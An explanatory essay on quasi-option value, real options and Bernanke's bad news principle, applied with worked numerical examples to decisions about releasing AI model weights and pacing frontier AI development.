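# Quasi-option value and irreversible choices in AI policy under uncertainty

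## Irreversible choices and why waiting can have value

Quasi-option value, a concept in environmental economics, is the gain from being able to make a later decision with better information because one has put off an irreversible step. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher named it in 1974, in a study of whether to develop wild land whose value nobody could yet judge. Economists who study business investment developed a closely related idea by asking when a firm should invest in a factory if it cannot recover the money.

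AI developers and governments face decisions with the same structure. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, and from then on anyone can copy and run the model. The developer cannot recall the copies, and on the day of release it does not know everything that people will do with them. The 1974 work established that a very common way of calculating whether to act is biased towards the irreversible step, and that this bias does not depend on attitudes to risk. The economic argument alone does not settle whether a given model should be released.

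### The ordinary rule

Governments often evaluate projects such as dams and roads by cost–benefit analysis, in which officials estimate each project's benefits and costs in money and compare the totals. This is hard because future benefits and costs are uncertain and occur at different times.

Analysts handle uncertainty with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 30. A risk-neutral person judges gambles by expected value alone, so they would value the ticket the same as a certain 30. Analysts compare sums that arrive at different dates by discounting the later ones, because money held today could earn a return. At 5 per cent a year, 105 due in a year is worth 100 now.

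Together these give the net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits minus costs of acting now, compared with never acting, with later amounts discounted. The NPV rule is to go ahead if the figure is positive. This works well enough for a project that its owner can easily reverse, or for an offer that really expires today. But the rule compares acting now only with never acting, and it is usually possible to act later instead.

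### The choice that "now or never" leaves out

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) manual on environmental cost–benefit analysis, gives the example of an authority that owns a forest and can either preserve it or clear it for farming. Clearing is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it later, or only at a high cost. If the authority clears the forest in the first of two periods, there is no forest to preserve in the second. The value of the crops is known, but nobody yet knows what the standing forest is worth, because it may hold very valuable genetic information or it may hold little.

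In the OECD's figures, a forest left standing through both periods brings a total of 320 if it turns out valuable and 60 if it turns out poor. If the authority waits and clears it in the second period, the total is 140. Suppose that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing at once brings 200 in either case.

| What the authority does | If the forest is valuable | If the forest is poor | Expected value |
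|---|---|---|---|
| Clears it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Preserves it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Waits one period, then chooses | 320 | 140 | 230 |

In the top two rows, clearing the forest now brings 10 more than committing to keep it. But the authority can also leave the forest alone for one period, find out which kind it has, and then decide. It would keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. Clearing late brings less than clearing early, but much more than the 60 from keeping a poor forest. On average, waiting brings 230, more than either commitment.

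The forest is the same in both rows, and the authority in the bottom row is no more risk-averse and values the forest no more highly than the one in the top row. It does better because it can act differently in the two cases. The analyst who averages first has to choose one action for a forest worth 190, when the real forest is worth either 320 or 60.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) notes that replacing uncertain future benefits with their average may look irrational, but that generations of cost–benefit analysts, including Fisher, have done it. The mistake is convenient because it reduces a branching set of later decisions to a single subtraction that an official can do today.

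Quasi-option value takes its name from the option, a right to take a step later without any duty to take it. The standard example in finance is the call option, which entitles its holder to buy a share at a fixed price. An authority that leaves its forest standing similarly keeps the right to clear it later. Economists say that a holder who takes the step exercises the option, which is then gone. Clearing the forest exercises an option in this sense, and so does releasing an AI model.

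A binding promise to preserve the forest forever would also give up the option. As the OECD points out, an authority that waits can always continue preserving, so it never does worse than one that has promised to preserve, and it does better whenever the forest proves poor enough to be worth clearing. The relevant comparison is therefore between clearing now and waiting. Immediate clearance has to be worth more than 230 to be justified, rather than the 190 required under the usual comparison.

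### Two origins

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) begins with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that empirical studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of chance as certain. Arrow and Fisher modeled a planner who chooses how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. The planner cannot undo development and learns more about the benefits of preservation over time. They found that this planner, even if risk-neutral, should be slower to develop than one who ignores the prospect of learning.

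The prefix "quasi" was meant to distinguish the 1974 concept from the "option value" that environmental economists already used. That older value is an adjustment to what people would pay to keep a resource available, and it depends on risk aversion (preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value). By Fisher's account, the older value can be positive or negative, while quasi-option value is never negative. Later writers often dropped the prefix, so readers have to check which option value is meant.

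Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in the same year, using the more concrete example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called the result the "irreversibility effect". A planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take the irreversible step more often than is best, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

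Meanwhile, a separate line of work developed on business investment. Ben Bernanke wanted to understand why investment rises and falls with the business cycle. His 1980 paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, assumed that firms cannot undo an investment and that news about its returns keeps arriving. Under those assumptions, a firm should invest only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Over the next decade, others used the mathematics of financial options to calculate the value of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the results together in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, which made the approach standard.

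Fisher retells Dixit and Pindyck's simplest case. A firm can build a factory that will produce one widget per period for ever. The firm knows today's price, and next period the price will either rise or fall and then stay there. The money spent on the factory is sunk, so the firm cannot get it back if the price falls. Under the NPV rule, the firm builds if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck also let the firm wait one period to see which way the price goes, and they treat the chance to build as a call option on the factory. Building uses up this option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the factory's cost.

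The forest and factory examples are closely related, though the two literatures paid each other little attention until the 1990s. Fisher argued that the basic models are formally equivalent. Being free to postpone has value because the firm learns while it waits and can use what it learns in a decision that is still open. However, the OECD reports that Christian Traeger showed in 2014 that the environmental and financial option values are distinct quantities with a definite relation between them. The distinction matters for correcting an NPV figure, but much less for understanding why "now or never" is the wrong question.

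### Three conditions

This argument for waiting applies only when a step is irreversible, its value is uncertain, and information will arrive in time to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, there may still be other reasons to wait.

If the authority could turn farmland back into the same forest at no cost, it would have no reason to wait. It could farm in the first period, see what the surveys found, and restore the trees if they proved valuable. Most real cases fall between full reversibility and total loss. The OECD gives the example of a secondary forest, which may grow on cleared land and look much like the old one but differ in its ecology. Spending can also be irreversible. A fishing fleet has few uses other than fishing, so its owners cannot recover what they paid if the fish run out. The reason to wait is weaker when a decision would cost less to reverse.

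Waiting has this value only when the outcome is uncertain. An authority that already knew its forest was poor would clear it today. According to the OECD's analysis, waiting can still help when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, as with some climate catastrophes, because evidence about those probabilities may emerge later. That seems right, but without at least rough odds no one can tell whether the benefit of waiting outweighs the losses from delay.

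The condition that people most easily take for granted is that waiting will bring new information. Someone has to learn something before the decision is due, and what they learn must be able to change the choice. If no surveys were under way, the authority would face the same decision next period knowing no more, and would have lost a harvest by waiting. If even a poor forest were worth more standing than cleared, the authority would preserve it whatever the surveys showed, so they would be worthless for this decision.

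Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can be the wrong choice. In the forest example, waiting means giving up the first period's crops. If clearing at once had brought 250 instead of 200, the authority should have cleared at once, since waiting brings only 230. Waiting can also allow further damage. Delaying action on global warming until the science improves, as some people propose, might avoid spending on controls that prove unnecessary, but the climate would keep changing in the meantime. The OECD notes that a fair calculation must count the extra damage against waiting. The basic result, that the prospect of learning favours restraint, applies to all-or-nothing choices and to cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. When a planner chooses how much to develop and benefits do not rise in proportion, the prospect of learning does not always call for more restraint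 now.

### Why the question is live for AI

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that society "may need the option to buy time". Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance. The statement asked the US government to help create that option by supporting work on the tools that would make a slowdown possible. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

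Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that September and called for slower progress, but he thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason that bears directly on the third condition. The models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, whereas researchers can learn a lot from current models. The 2023 letter did include a plan for the six months, mainly shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators. But much of that plan involved building things, and having time to do that is a separate benefit from learning. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule that would make the length of the wait depend on learning. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company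 would commit not to cross set limits on its models until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

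## Quasi-option value: the gain from deciding with better information

In the forest example, the authority did 40 better by waiting than by promising to preserve, and all 40 came from the surveys. Without them, an authority that waited would still have preserved the forest in the second period, because clearing was worth 140 and preserving was worth 190 on average. In other cases, waiting can have value apart from learning. A developer that holds back an AI model can still release it next year, and that later release may be worth something even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. An analyst has to separate this value from the gain that learning brings.

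### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two gains with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A decision-maker chooses in each of two periods whether to take some step. The variable x₁ equals 1 if they take it in the first period and 0 if they wait, and x₂ is defined in the same way for the second period. The step is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. A decision-maker who waits in the first period can still choose either option in the second.

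The payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period plus u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is whatever the decision-maker does not know today, such as the worth of a standing forest or whether a model is dangerous. Any news about θ arrives between the periods, and its arrival does not depend on whether anyone has taken the step. That independence is a large assumption for AI. E[ ] is the expected value over θ.

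Acting now has a single value, V(1), however much anyone learns later, because nothing is left to decide. The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker can do next:

- V_l(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. They learn θ and then pick the better x₂ for it.
- V_p(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. They can still act in the second period, but they know no more than before.
- V_n(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. They can never act.

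The formulas for V_l(0) and V_p(0) differ only in the order of "max" and "E". Someone who expects to learn chooses the best action for each θ and then averages the results. Someone who doesn't expect to learn has to average each action's results over θ first, then choose one action for all values of θ.

The definitions follow by subtraction:

- NPV = V(1) − V_n(0)
- QOV = V_l(0) − V_p(0)
- SOV = V_p(0) − V_n(0)

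Quasi-option value (QOV) is what someone who waits gains from learning (40 in the forest example). Simple option value (SOV), a term Traeger introduced, is what someone who waits gains from still being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything. Their sum, V_l(0) − V_n(0), is the whole advantage of waiting over giving up the step for good.

Acting now is better than waiting when V(1) exceeds V_l(0). Subtracting V_n(0) from both sides gives the equivalent condition NPV > QOV + SOV. Comparing NPV with QOV alone is enough only when NPV is below QOV, in which case waiting is better. If NPV is above QOV, waiting may still be better, because the decision-maker could also gain SOV by waiting.

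### The release example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. The model is harmful with probability 0.2. In each period after release, it yields +10 if it is benign and −30 if it is harmful. There are two periods and no discounting. Nobody can undo a release, and an unreleased model yields nothing. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

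| What the developer does | If the model is benign | If the model is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then releases | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Waits, learns the truth, then chooses | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never releases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now brings an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in all, while never releasing brings 0. The NPV of releasing now is therefore 4, so the developer releases under the ordinary rule.

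A developer that waits and learns the truth will publish a benign model and withhold a harmful one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it waits but learns nothing, it faces the same gamble with only one period left, and takes it because it is worth 2. QOV is 8 − 2 = 6 and SOV is 2 − 0 = 2. Their sum is 8, which is more than the NPV of 4, so the developer should wait even though releasing now has a positive expected value.

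The 6 comes entirely from the harmful case, which has probability 0.2 and in which a developer that has learned the truth gets 0 instead of −30. Four times in five, the developer will have held back a harmless model for a whole period and lost 10. People will complain about this afterwards, and they will be right that it was a loss, but the calculation already includes it.

If nobody learns anything, delaying by one period lowers the expected value by 2, which is NPV minus SOV. The economists Mensink and Requate, in a 2005 paper that Traeger discusses, give this figure the opposite sign (−2) and call it the "pure postponement value".

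Impatience increases the loss from waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so its NPV is 1. Let β be today's value of one unit received next period. Delay without learning is worth β, and learning adds β/2, because an investor who learns that the investment will pay nothing saves the outlay. Waiting is therefore better only if 1.5β is more than 1, so an investor who discounts the next period by more than a third should invest immediately. Waiting is easier to justify in the release example, where releasing now is worth 2 + 2β and waiting to learn is worth 8β, so waiting is better for any β above 1/3.

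### How likely harm has to be

This result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability of harm. If the probability is p instead, releasing now is worth 20 − 80p, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 10 − 10p. Releasing now is better only when p is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A developer that expects to learn nothing would get 10 − 40p from a late release, half of what it would get from an immediate one, so it should release at once if p is below 1/4 and not at all if p is higher.

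So the prospect of learning changes today's decision only when the chance of harm lies between 1/7 and 1/4. Below 1/7, the expected benefit lost by waiting a period exceeds the value of the knowledge. Above 1/4, the NPV is negative, so the developer would hold back today even without the prospect of learning. As Traeger notes of a similar case, getting that decision right doesn't require the idea of quasi-option value. Learning is still valuable there because it can lead the developer to publish a model that it would otherwise never have published. At p = 0.3, a developer that learns the truth can expect 7 from such a model.

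The band is this narrow partly because the example is short. Suppose the model's effects last five periods instead of two, and a developer that waits one period learns whether the model is harmful. The developer still gives up one period of benefits by waiting, but now prevents five periods of possible harm instead of two. The threshold with learning drops from 1/7 to 1/16, while the threshold without learning stays at 1/4. The two-period figures therefore understate the case for waiting when a harmful release would go on doing damage for years, but they are about right, or even overstate it, when people could contain the damage after a period or so.

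### Never negative, and still not decisive

A decision-maker who receives news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Free information therefore cannot make waiting worse, and QOV cannot be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the formal version using Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the best payoffs is at least as large as the best average payoff. In the release example, these are 8 and 2.

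QOV is zero, however, when no possible news would change the later choice, as with a forest worth keeping whatever the surveys show. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also called *Quasi-Option Value*, reached the same conclusion in a model with many periods. If every message the planner might receive is good news, or every one is bad, better information does not change what the planner should do today. If a developer would release a model's weights whatever a safety study found, the study has no quasi-option value for the release decision.

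A positive QOV does not mean that waiting is right. In the release example with a 10 per cent chance of harm, releasing now is worth 12 and waiting to learn is worth 9. The developer should therefore release at once, although QOV is 3 and SOV is 6.

In 1984 A. M. Freeman published an article that appeared to deny that QOV is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, traced the disagreement to a confusion between QOV and the net benefit of preserving, V_l(0) − V(1). The net benefit can be positive or negative. At a 10 per cent chance of harm it is −3, while QOV is +3. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong. In the 1974 paper, irreversibility lowers the benefits of development, and the planner still has to weigh those benefits against the costs "in the usual way".

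Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that QOV is a correction for averaging over possible findings before working out what a regulator would do after each one, rather than a separate benefit to be estimated on its own. An analyst who has already worked out those responses has included QOV, so adding a line for "option value" would count it twice.

The correction can be large. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) analysed a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a corn that farmers need not replant every year, but only if the land stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann put the chance of any benefit from preservation at 25 per cent. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it, yet QOV still came to $328 million. The planner should have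 developed at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

### What the information itself is worth

QOV is easily confused with the value of information, an older idea in decision theory. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can do with learning than without it, choosing the best first step in each case. In the release example, the developer's best choice with learning is to wait, which is worth 8, and its best choice without learning is to release now, which is worth 4. The value of information is therefore 4, while QOV is 6.

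The figures differ because QOV is calculated as if the developer waits in either case. It compares 8 with the 2 that an uninformed developer would get by waiting, although an uninformed developer would not have waited. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that QOV is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983), reporting an earlier version of Hanemann's work, explains that QOV is always at least as large as the value of information. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, the information is worth nothing because the developer should release now with or without it, but QOV is still 3. At 30 per cent, QOV and the value of information are both 7.

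The distinction matters when learning costs money. Suppose the study that would reveal the truth costs 5. A developer that compares this with a QOV of 6 will buy the study and end up with 8 − 5 = 3, when it could have had 4 by releasing at once. It should pay at most 4, the value of the information.

### When the choice is one of degree

The 1974 result, that the prospect of learning favours restraint, holds for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann showed that it can fail when a planner is free to choose any level of development in between.

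An invented example shows how this can happen. A developer can publish nothing, a small model, or both the small model and a full one. In the second period, it will become clear whether people who defend computer systems can manage with the small model or need the full one, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the small model is enough, publishing it alone is worth 10 and publishing both is worth 0. If they need the full model, publishing both is worth 10 and publishing the small one alone is worth 0. Publishing nothing is worth 6 in either case. Publishing anything in the first period adds 0.5.

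A developer that will learn nothing should publish nothing, which is worth 6, compared with 5.5 for either kind of early release. If the developer will learn the truth, publishing nothing now is worth 10, but publishing the small model now and adding the full one later if defenders need it is worth 10.5. Publishing nothing is a compromise that makes sense only without learning, so the prospect of learning favours an irreversible step today.

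QOV is still positive in this case, at 10 − 6 = 4, but another meaning of the term gives a different answer. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher described QOV as a reduction in the net benefits of development, while later writers treated it as a "shadow tax". A shadow tax is the charge on development that would lead a planner who ignores learning to choose correctly. Graham-Tomasi proposed calling this charge a quasi-option tax, to distinguish it from the value. The two are equal in a simple all-or-nothing choice. In the small model they have opposite signs, because an official would have to subsidise early release to correct the uninformed developer.

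Economists disagree about how often this happens. Graham-Tomasi (1993) found that, without further restrictions on the model, the tax can be positive or negative. Restraint follows only if the extra information one can use by staying flexible is worth more than what one gives up to stay flexible. Analytical and numerical results in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper published by the research institute Resources for the Future, suggest that the prospect of learning favours restraint more widely than economists had generally recognised. One exception is when the planner strongly prefers benefits to be even over time. Fisher and Krutilla also show that the original result holds for land that a planner can divide into separate tracts, provided that developing one tract does not affect the benefits of another.

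The original result applies fairly well to the decision to publish a particular set of weights, which is close to a yes-or-no choice. How fast to let AI capabilities grow is a question of degree, where "we will know more later, so do less now" is a reasonable first guess that needs checking against the actual choices.

### Break-even analysis

Nobody can confidently estimate the inputs to the release example for a real model. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find the same difficulty in judging proposed AI rules, because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and some of the possible harms are close to existential. One method they consider is break-even analysis, in which the analyst leaves one input unknown and works out how large it would have to be to change the decision. US regulators already do this when they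 can estimate what a rule will cost but not the monetary value of its benefits.

When deciding whether to wait, it is natural to treat the chance of learning as the unknown. Suppose the developer learns the truth before the second period with probability q, and otherwise learns nothing. Waiting is then worth 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q, which is more than 4 when q exceeds 1/3. More generally, waiting is better when q exceeds (NPV − SOV) / QOV, the loss from delaying without learning divided by the value of learning everything.

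Judging whether q is at least one-third is much easier than estimating q itself. The developer does not need to know whether the chance of learning is 50 or 70 per cent, since it should wait in either case. The threshold is also useful because anyone who proposes a delay has to name work with at least a one-in-three chance of settling in time whether the model is harmful. If there is no such work, q is close to zero and the delay simply loses 2.

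The answer does depend rather sharply on the other inputs. With the same payoffs but different chances of harm, the break-even chance of learning is as follows.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Waiting wins if the chance of learning is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | no chance is high enough |
| 15% | 89% |
| 18% | 52% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 22% | 18% |
| 24% | 6% |

Someone who puts the chance of harm at 15 per cent should wait only if waiting is nearly certain to be informative, while someone who puts it at 24 per cent should wait for almost any serious research. Few people could defend one of those estimates against the other for a new model, so a single break-even figure would suggest too much precision. A table like this one avoids that problem, and also shows when people who seem to disagree about research prospects actually disagree about how dangerous the model is.

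Most real tests are informative but imperfect, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If a test never flags a benign model as harmful, it has to detect more than a third of harmful models to justify the wait. If it wrongly flags one benign model in ten, it has to detect about 47 per cent of harmful ones, because the developer loses the benefits of a good release with each false alarm.

An analyst can instead leave open how quickly adversaries could find a substitute for a model that its developer withheld. Commey (2026) takes this approach in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which compares controlled access with several forms of open-weight release. In a simple linear version of the comparison, broad release becomes the better policy once adversaries can find substitutes faster than a certain threshold, if such a threshold exists. A reviewer would then need to judge only whether adversaries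 could replace a given model faster than that. Commey warns, however, that irreversible losses can reverse the ranking.

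## Real options: when a worthwhile commitment should still wait

In the release example, the developer can put off its decision by one period. The owner of an undeveloped oil field can usually wait as long as it likes, and it keeps learning about oil prices while it waits. Economists call a right like this a real option, to distinguish it from a financial option on shares. Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977, and over the next two decades economists worked out how far a project's value should exceed its cost before the owner commits to it.

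### The option as part of the cost

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives figures for Dixit and Pindyck's widget factory, using one-year periods. The factory costs 800 to build and nothing to run. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will go to 150 or 50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected revenue from building today has a present value of 1,100, so the NPV is 300. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of 386.

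The option to build is therefore worth 386. Pindyck adds this to the 800 to get a full cost of 1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than 642, the firm should build immediately, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a low price.

A firm that could remove all its price risk by selling widgets in advance would still do better to wait, because the hedge leaves the value of building today at 300.

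### A rule for when to stop waiting

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, analysed a firm with an investment opportunity that never expires. The firm can pay a sunk cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. It knows V today but not what V will be later. McDonald and Siegel assumed that V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means its percentage changes are random, independent of earlier changes and equally variable at all times. The volatility, σ, measures how large these changes typically are over a year.

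The firm's best plan is to invest when V first reaches some threshold C. A higher threshold brings a larger profit, C − I, but V takes longer to get there and may never do so. McDonald and Siegel showed that a payment of 1 on the day V reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number greater than 1. The firm should therefore choose the C that maximises (C − I) × (V/C)^β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold, V*:

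V* = [β/(β − 1)] · I

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the discount rate and δ is the payout rate, the yearly return (as a share of V) that the firm forgoes until it owns the project. Pindyck compares δ to the rent from an apartment building, which an investor doesn't receive while still deciding whether to buy.

If r and δ are both 4 per cent, the formula for β simplifies to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). With a volatility of 20 per cent, β is 2 and V* is 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With a volatility of 40 per cent, β is about 1.37 and V* is about 3.7I. These volatilities are ordinary, and Pindyck describes 20 or 30 per cent as conservative for many projects.

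In the first case, suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, so its NPV is zero. If the firm plans to invest when V reaches 200, the opportunity is worth 100 × (1/2)², or 25. If it plans to invest at 150 or at 300, the opportunity is worth only about 22. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare choosing this threshold to setting a price. A shop that charges more earns more on each sale but sells less, and a firm that holds out for a higher V earns a larger profit but waits longer for it.

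The threshold depends on the payout rate as much as on volatility. With r at 4 per cent, the project's value must reach the following multiples of its cost.

| Payout rate forgone by waiting (δ) | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 29% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last row describes a project whose value tends to fall at 25 per cent a year, which is probably closer to the case of an AI model that newer models will soon overtake. Its owner should still wait until the project is worth more than it costs, but the margin need not be large. As δ rises further, the rule approaches the ordinary NPV rule. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

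Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable and makes its owner slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had by then fallen and become harder to predict.

### How the two option values are related

The Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the value of being free to act now or later, minus the value of a now-or-never choice. In Traeger's notation it is

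DPOV = max{V(1), V_l(0)} − max{V(1), V_n(0)}

In the release example, DPOV is max{4, 8} − max{4, 0}, or 4, whereas QOV is 6. Both start with the 8 that the developer gets by waiting and learning. DPOV subtracts the 4 that the developer would get if it had to decide today, while QOV subtracts the 2 that it would get by waiting, learning nothing and releasing late.

Fisher's 2000 argument that the two values are equivalent contains a mistake that is easy to see with these figures. Fisher's version of the Dixit–Pindyck value is max{4, 8} − max{4, 2}. Fisher cancelled the 4 because it appears in both brackets, which leaves 8 − 2 = 6. But 4 is the larger number in the second bracket, so the answer is 8 − 4 = 4.

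Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the error and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and the pure postponement value. The pure postponement value is −2 in the release example, so the two add up to 4. Fisher accepted the correction in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

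Fisher was right in some cases. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) suggests that Fisher had in mind a planner who would preserve the land today even without expecting to learn, whereas Mensink and Requate considered only an investor who would go ahead. Traeger gives a formula that covers both. If waiting is better and NPV is positive, DPOV equals QOV + SOV − NPV, which is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 in the release example. If NPV is negative, DPOV equals QOV + SOV. If acting now is better, DPOV is zero.

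| Chance that the model is harmful | NPV | SOV | QOV | DPOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Release now |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Wait |

The 2015 finance paper concludes that analysts should use DPOV instead of QOV, because QOV is not enough to decide without SOV. Traeger agrees that DPOV is the simpler decision rule, but finds QOV and SOV more useful for showing where the gain from waiting comes from.

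For AI, Traeger's point seems more important, because people want delays for different reasons. Suppose that releasing a model today would bring −2, because it can exploit software flaws that nobody has fixed, and that releasing it next period would bring 3, because engineers will have fixed them by then. DPOV is 3, all of it SOV, and QOV is zero. Anyone who defends this delay has to show that the engineers will finish the repairs, but doesn't need evidence about the progress of safety research, which would be essential if the delay relied on QOV.

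### The bad news principle

Bernanke's rule for when to commit needs no option pricing. An investor should commit now only if waiting would give up more than the expected loss it would avoid, which is the chance of learning next period that the commitment was a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the release example, waiting one period gives up an expected benefit of 2 and avoids an expected loss of 6 (a 0.2 chance of losing 30 in the second period), so waiting is better by 4.

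The 10 that a benign model yields in the second period does not affect this comparison, because the developer collects it whether it releases the model now or later. If it were 1,000 instead, releasing now would be worth 796 and waiting 800, so waiting would still be better by 4. Bernanke called this the bad news principle, which says that, given the current return, only the severity of possible bad news affects the willingness to invest now. The chance that a model will be enormously valuable later is therefore a good reason to release it eventually, but not to release it today.

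Immediate benefits weigh against delay. If a benign model yielded 20 in the first period, delay would give up an expected 10 to avoid a loss of 6, and the developer should release at once. The case for early release is therefore much stronger for a medical model that could save lives this year than for one whose benefits are larger but years away.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extended the principle to projects with many periods. A regulation that reduces only very high profits, above the level at which a firm would enter anyway, therefore makes the project less valuable but does not change when the firm enters. By the same reasoning, a tax on exceptional profits from AI need not delay a release, while liability for harm could, because it makes the bad outcome worse for the developer.

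The good outcome cancels out of the comparison between releasing now and waiting only if its full benefit is still available after the wait. If a benign model released late would yield 5 instead of 10, waiting would be worth 4, the same as releasing now. A developer that expects waiting to eliminate more than half of the benefit should therefore release immediately.

### What carries over to AI

If V follows geometric Brownian motion, it never falls below zero, so a firm that invests can lose no more than the investment cost I. A harmful open-weight model can do damage to society worth far more than its developer spent on it. It is also unclear what would count as I, since the developer has already paid for training and can publish the weights for almost nothing. The main downside of release is uncertain future harm.

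McDonald and Siegel's version of the rule fits this case better. In one of their examples, a government is considering a canal through Everglades National Park, and the cost includes the lost value of the park, which can change over time. When both benefits and costs are random, the government should build once the ratio of benefits to costs is high enough. The relevant volatility is that of the ratio, and it depends on whether benefits and costs move together.

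Suppose that a model's expected benefits and expected harms each have a volatility of 20 per cent and no trend, with r at 4 per cent. If they move independently, release should wait until the benefits are about 2.6 times the harms. If their correlation is 0.5, the required multiple falls to 2. If they always rise and fall in the same proportion, the multiple is 1 and there is no reason to wait, however uncertain both are. This could matter a great deal in practice, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers and defenders alike, so news that it is more capable than people thought may raise both estimates without changing which is larger.

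More uncertainty therefore does not always strengthen the case for waiting. In the formula, σ measures how much the estimate of V will move, and people can be very unsure about a model while expecting no news that would change their estimate. Bernanke likewise argues that uncertainty does not affect investors' decisions if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Greater uncertainty about the upside does not strengthen the case for waiting either. In the release example, if a benign model might yield either 0 or 20 in the second period, instead of a certain 10, the advantage of waiting is still 4.

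Even in business, it is hard to know what random process a project's value follows. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) notes that this problem is often worse for real options than for financial ones, because the underlying asset may not be tradable or its value fully observable. Pindyck adds that without a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, a firm can still calculate a threshold but has no theory for determining the correct discount rate. A new AI model has no price history and no close substitute on the stock market, so multiples such as 2 or 3.7 would be spurious. Bernanke's comparison only requires a developer to estimate what would be lost by waiting one period, how likely it is to discover a serious problem in that period, and how much harm the discovery would prevent.

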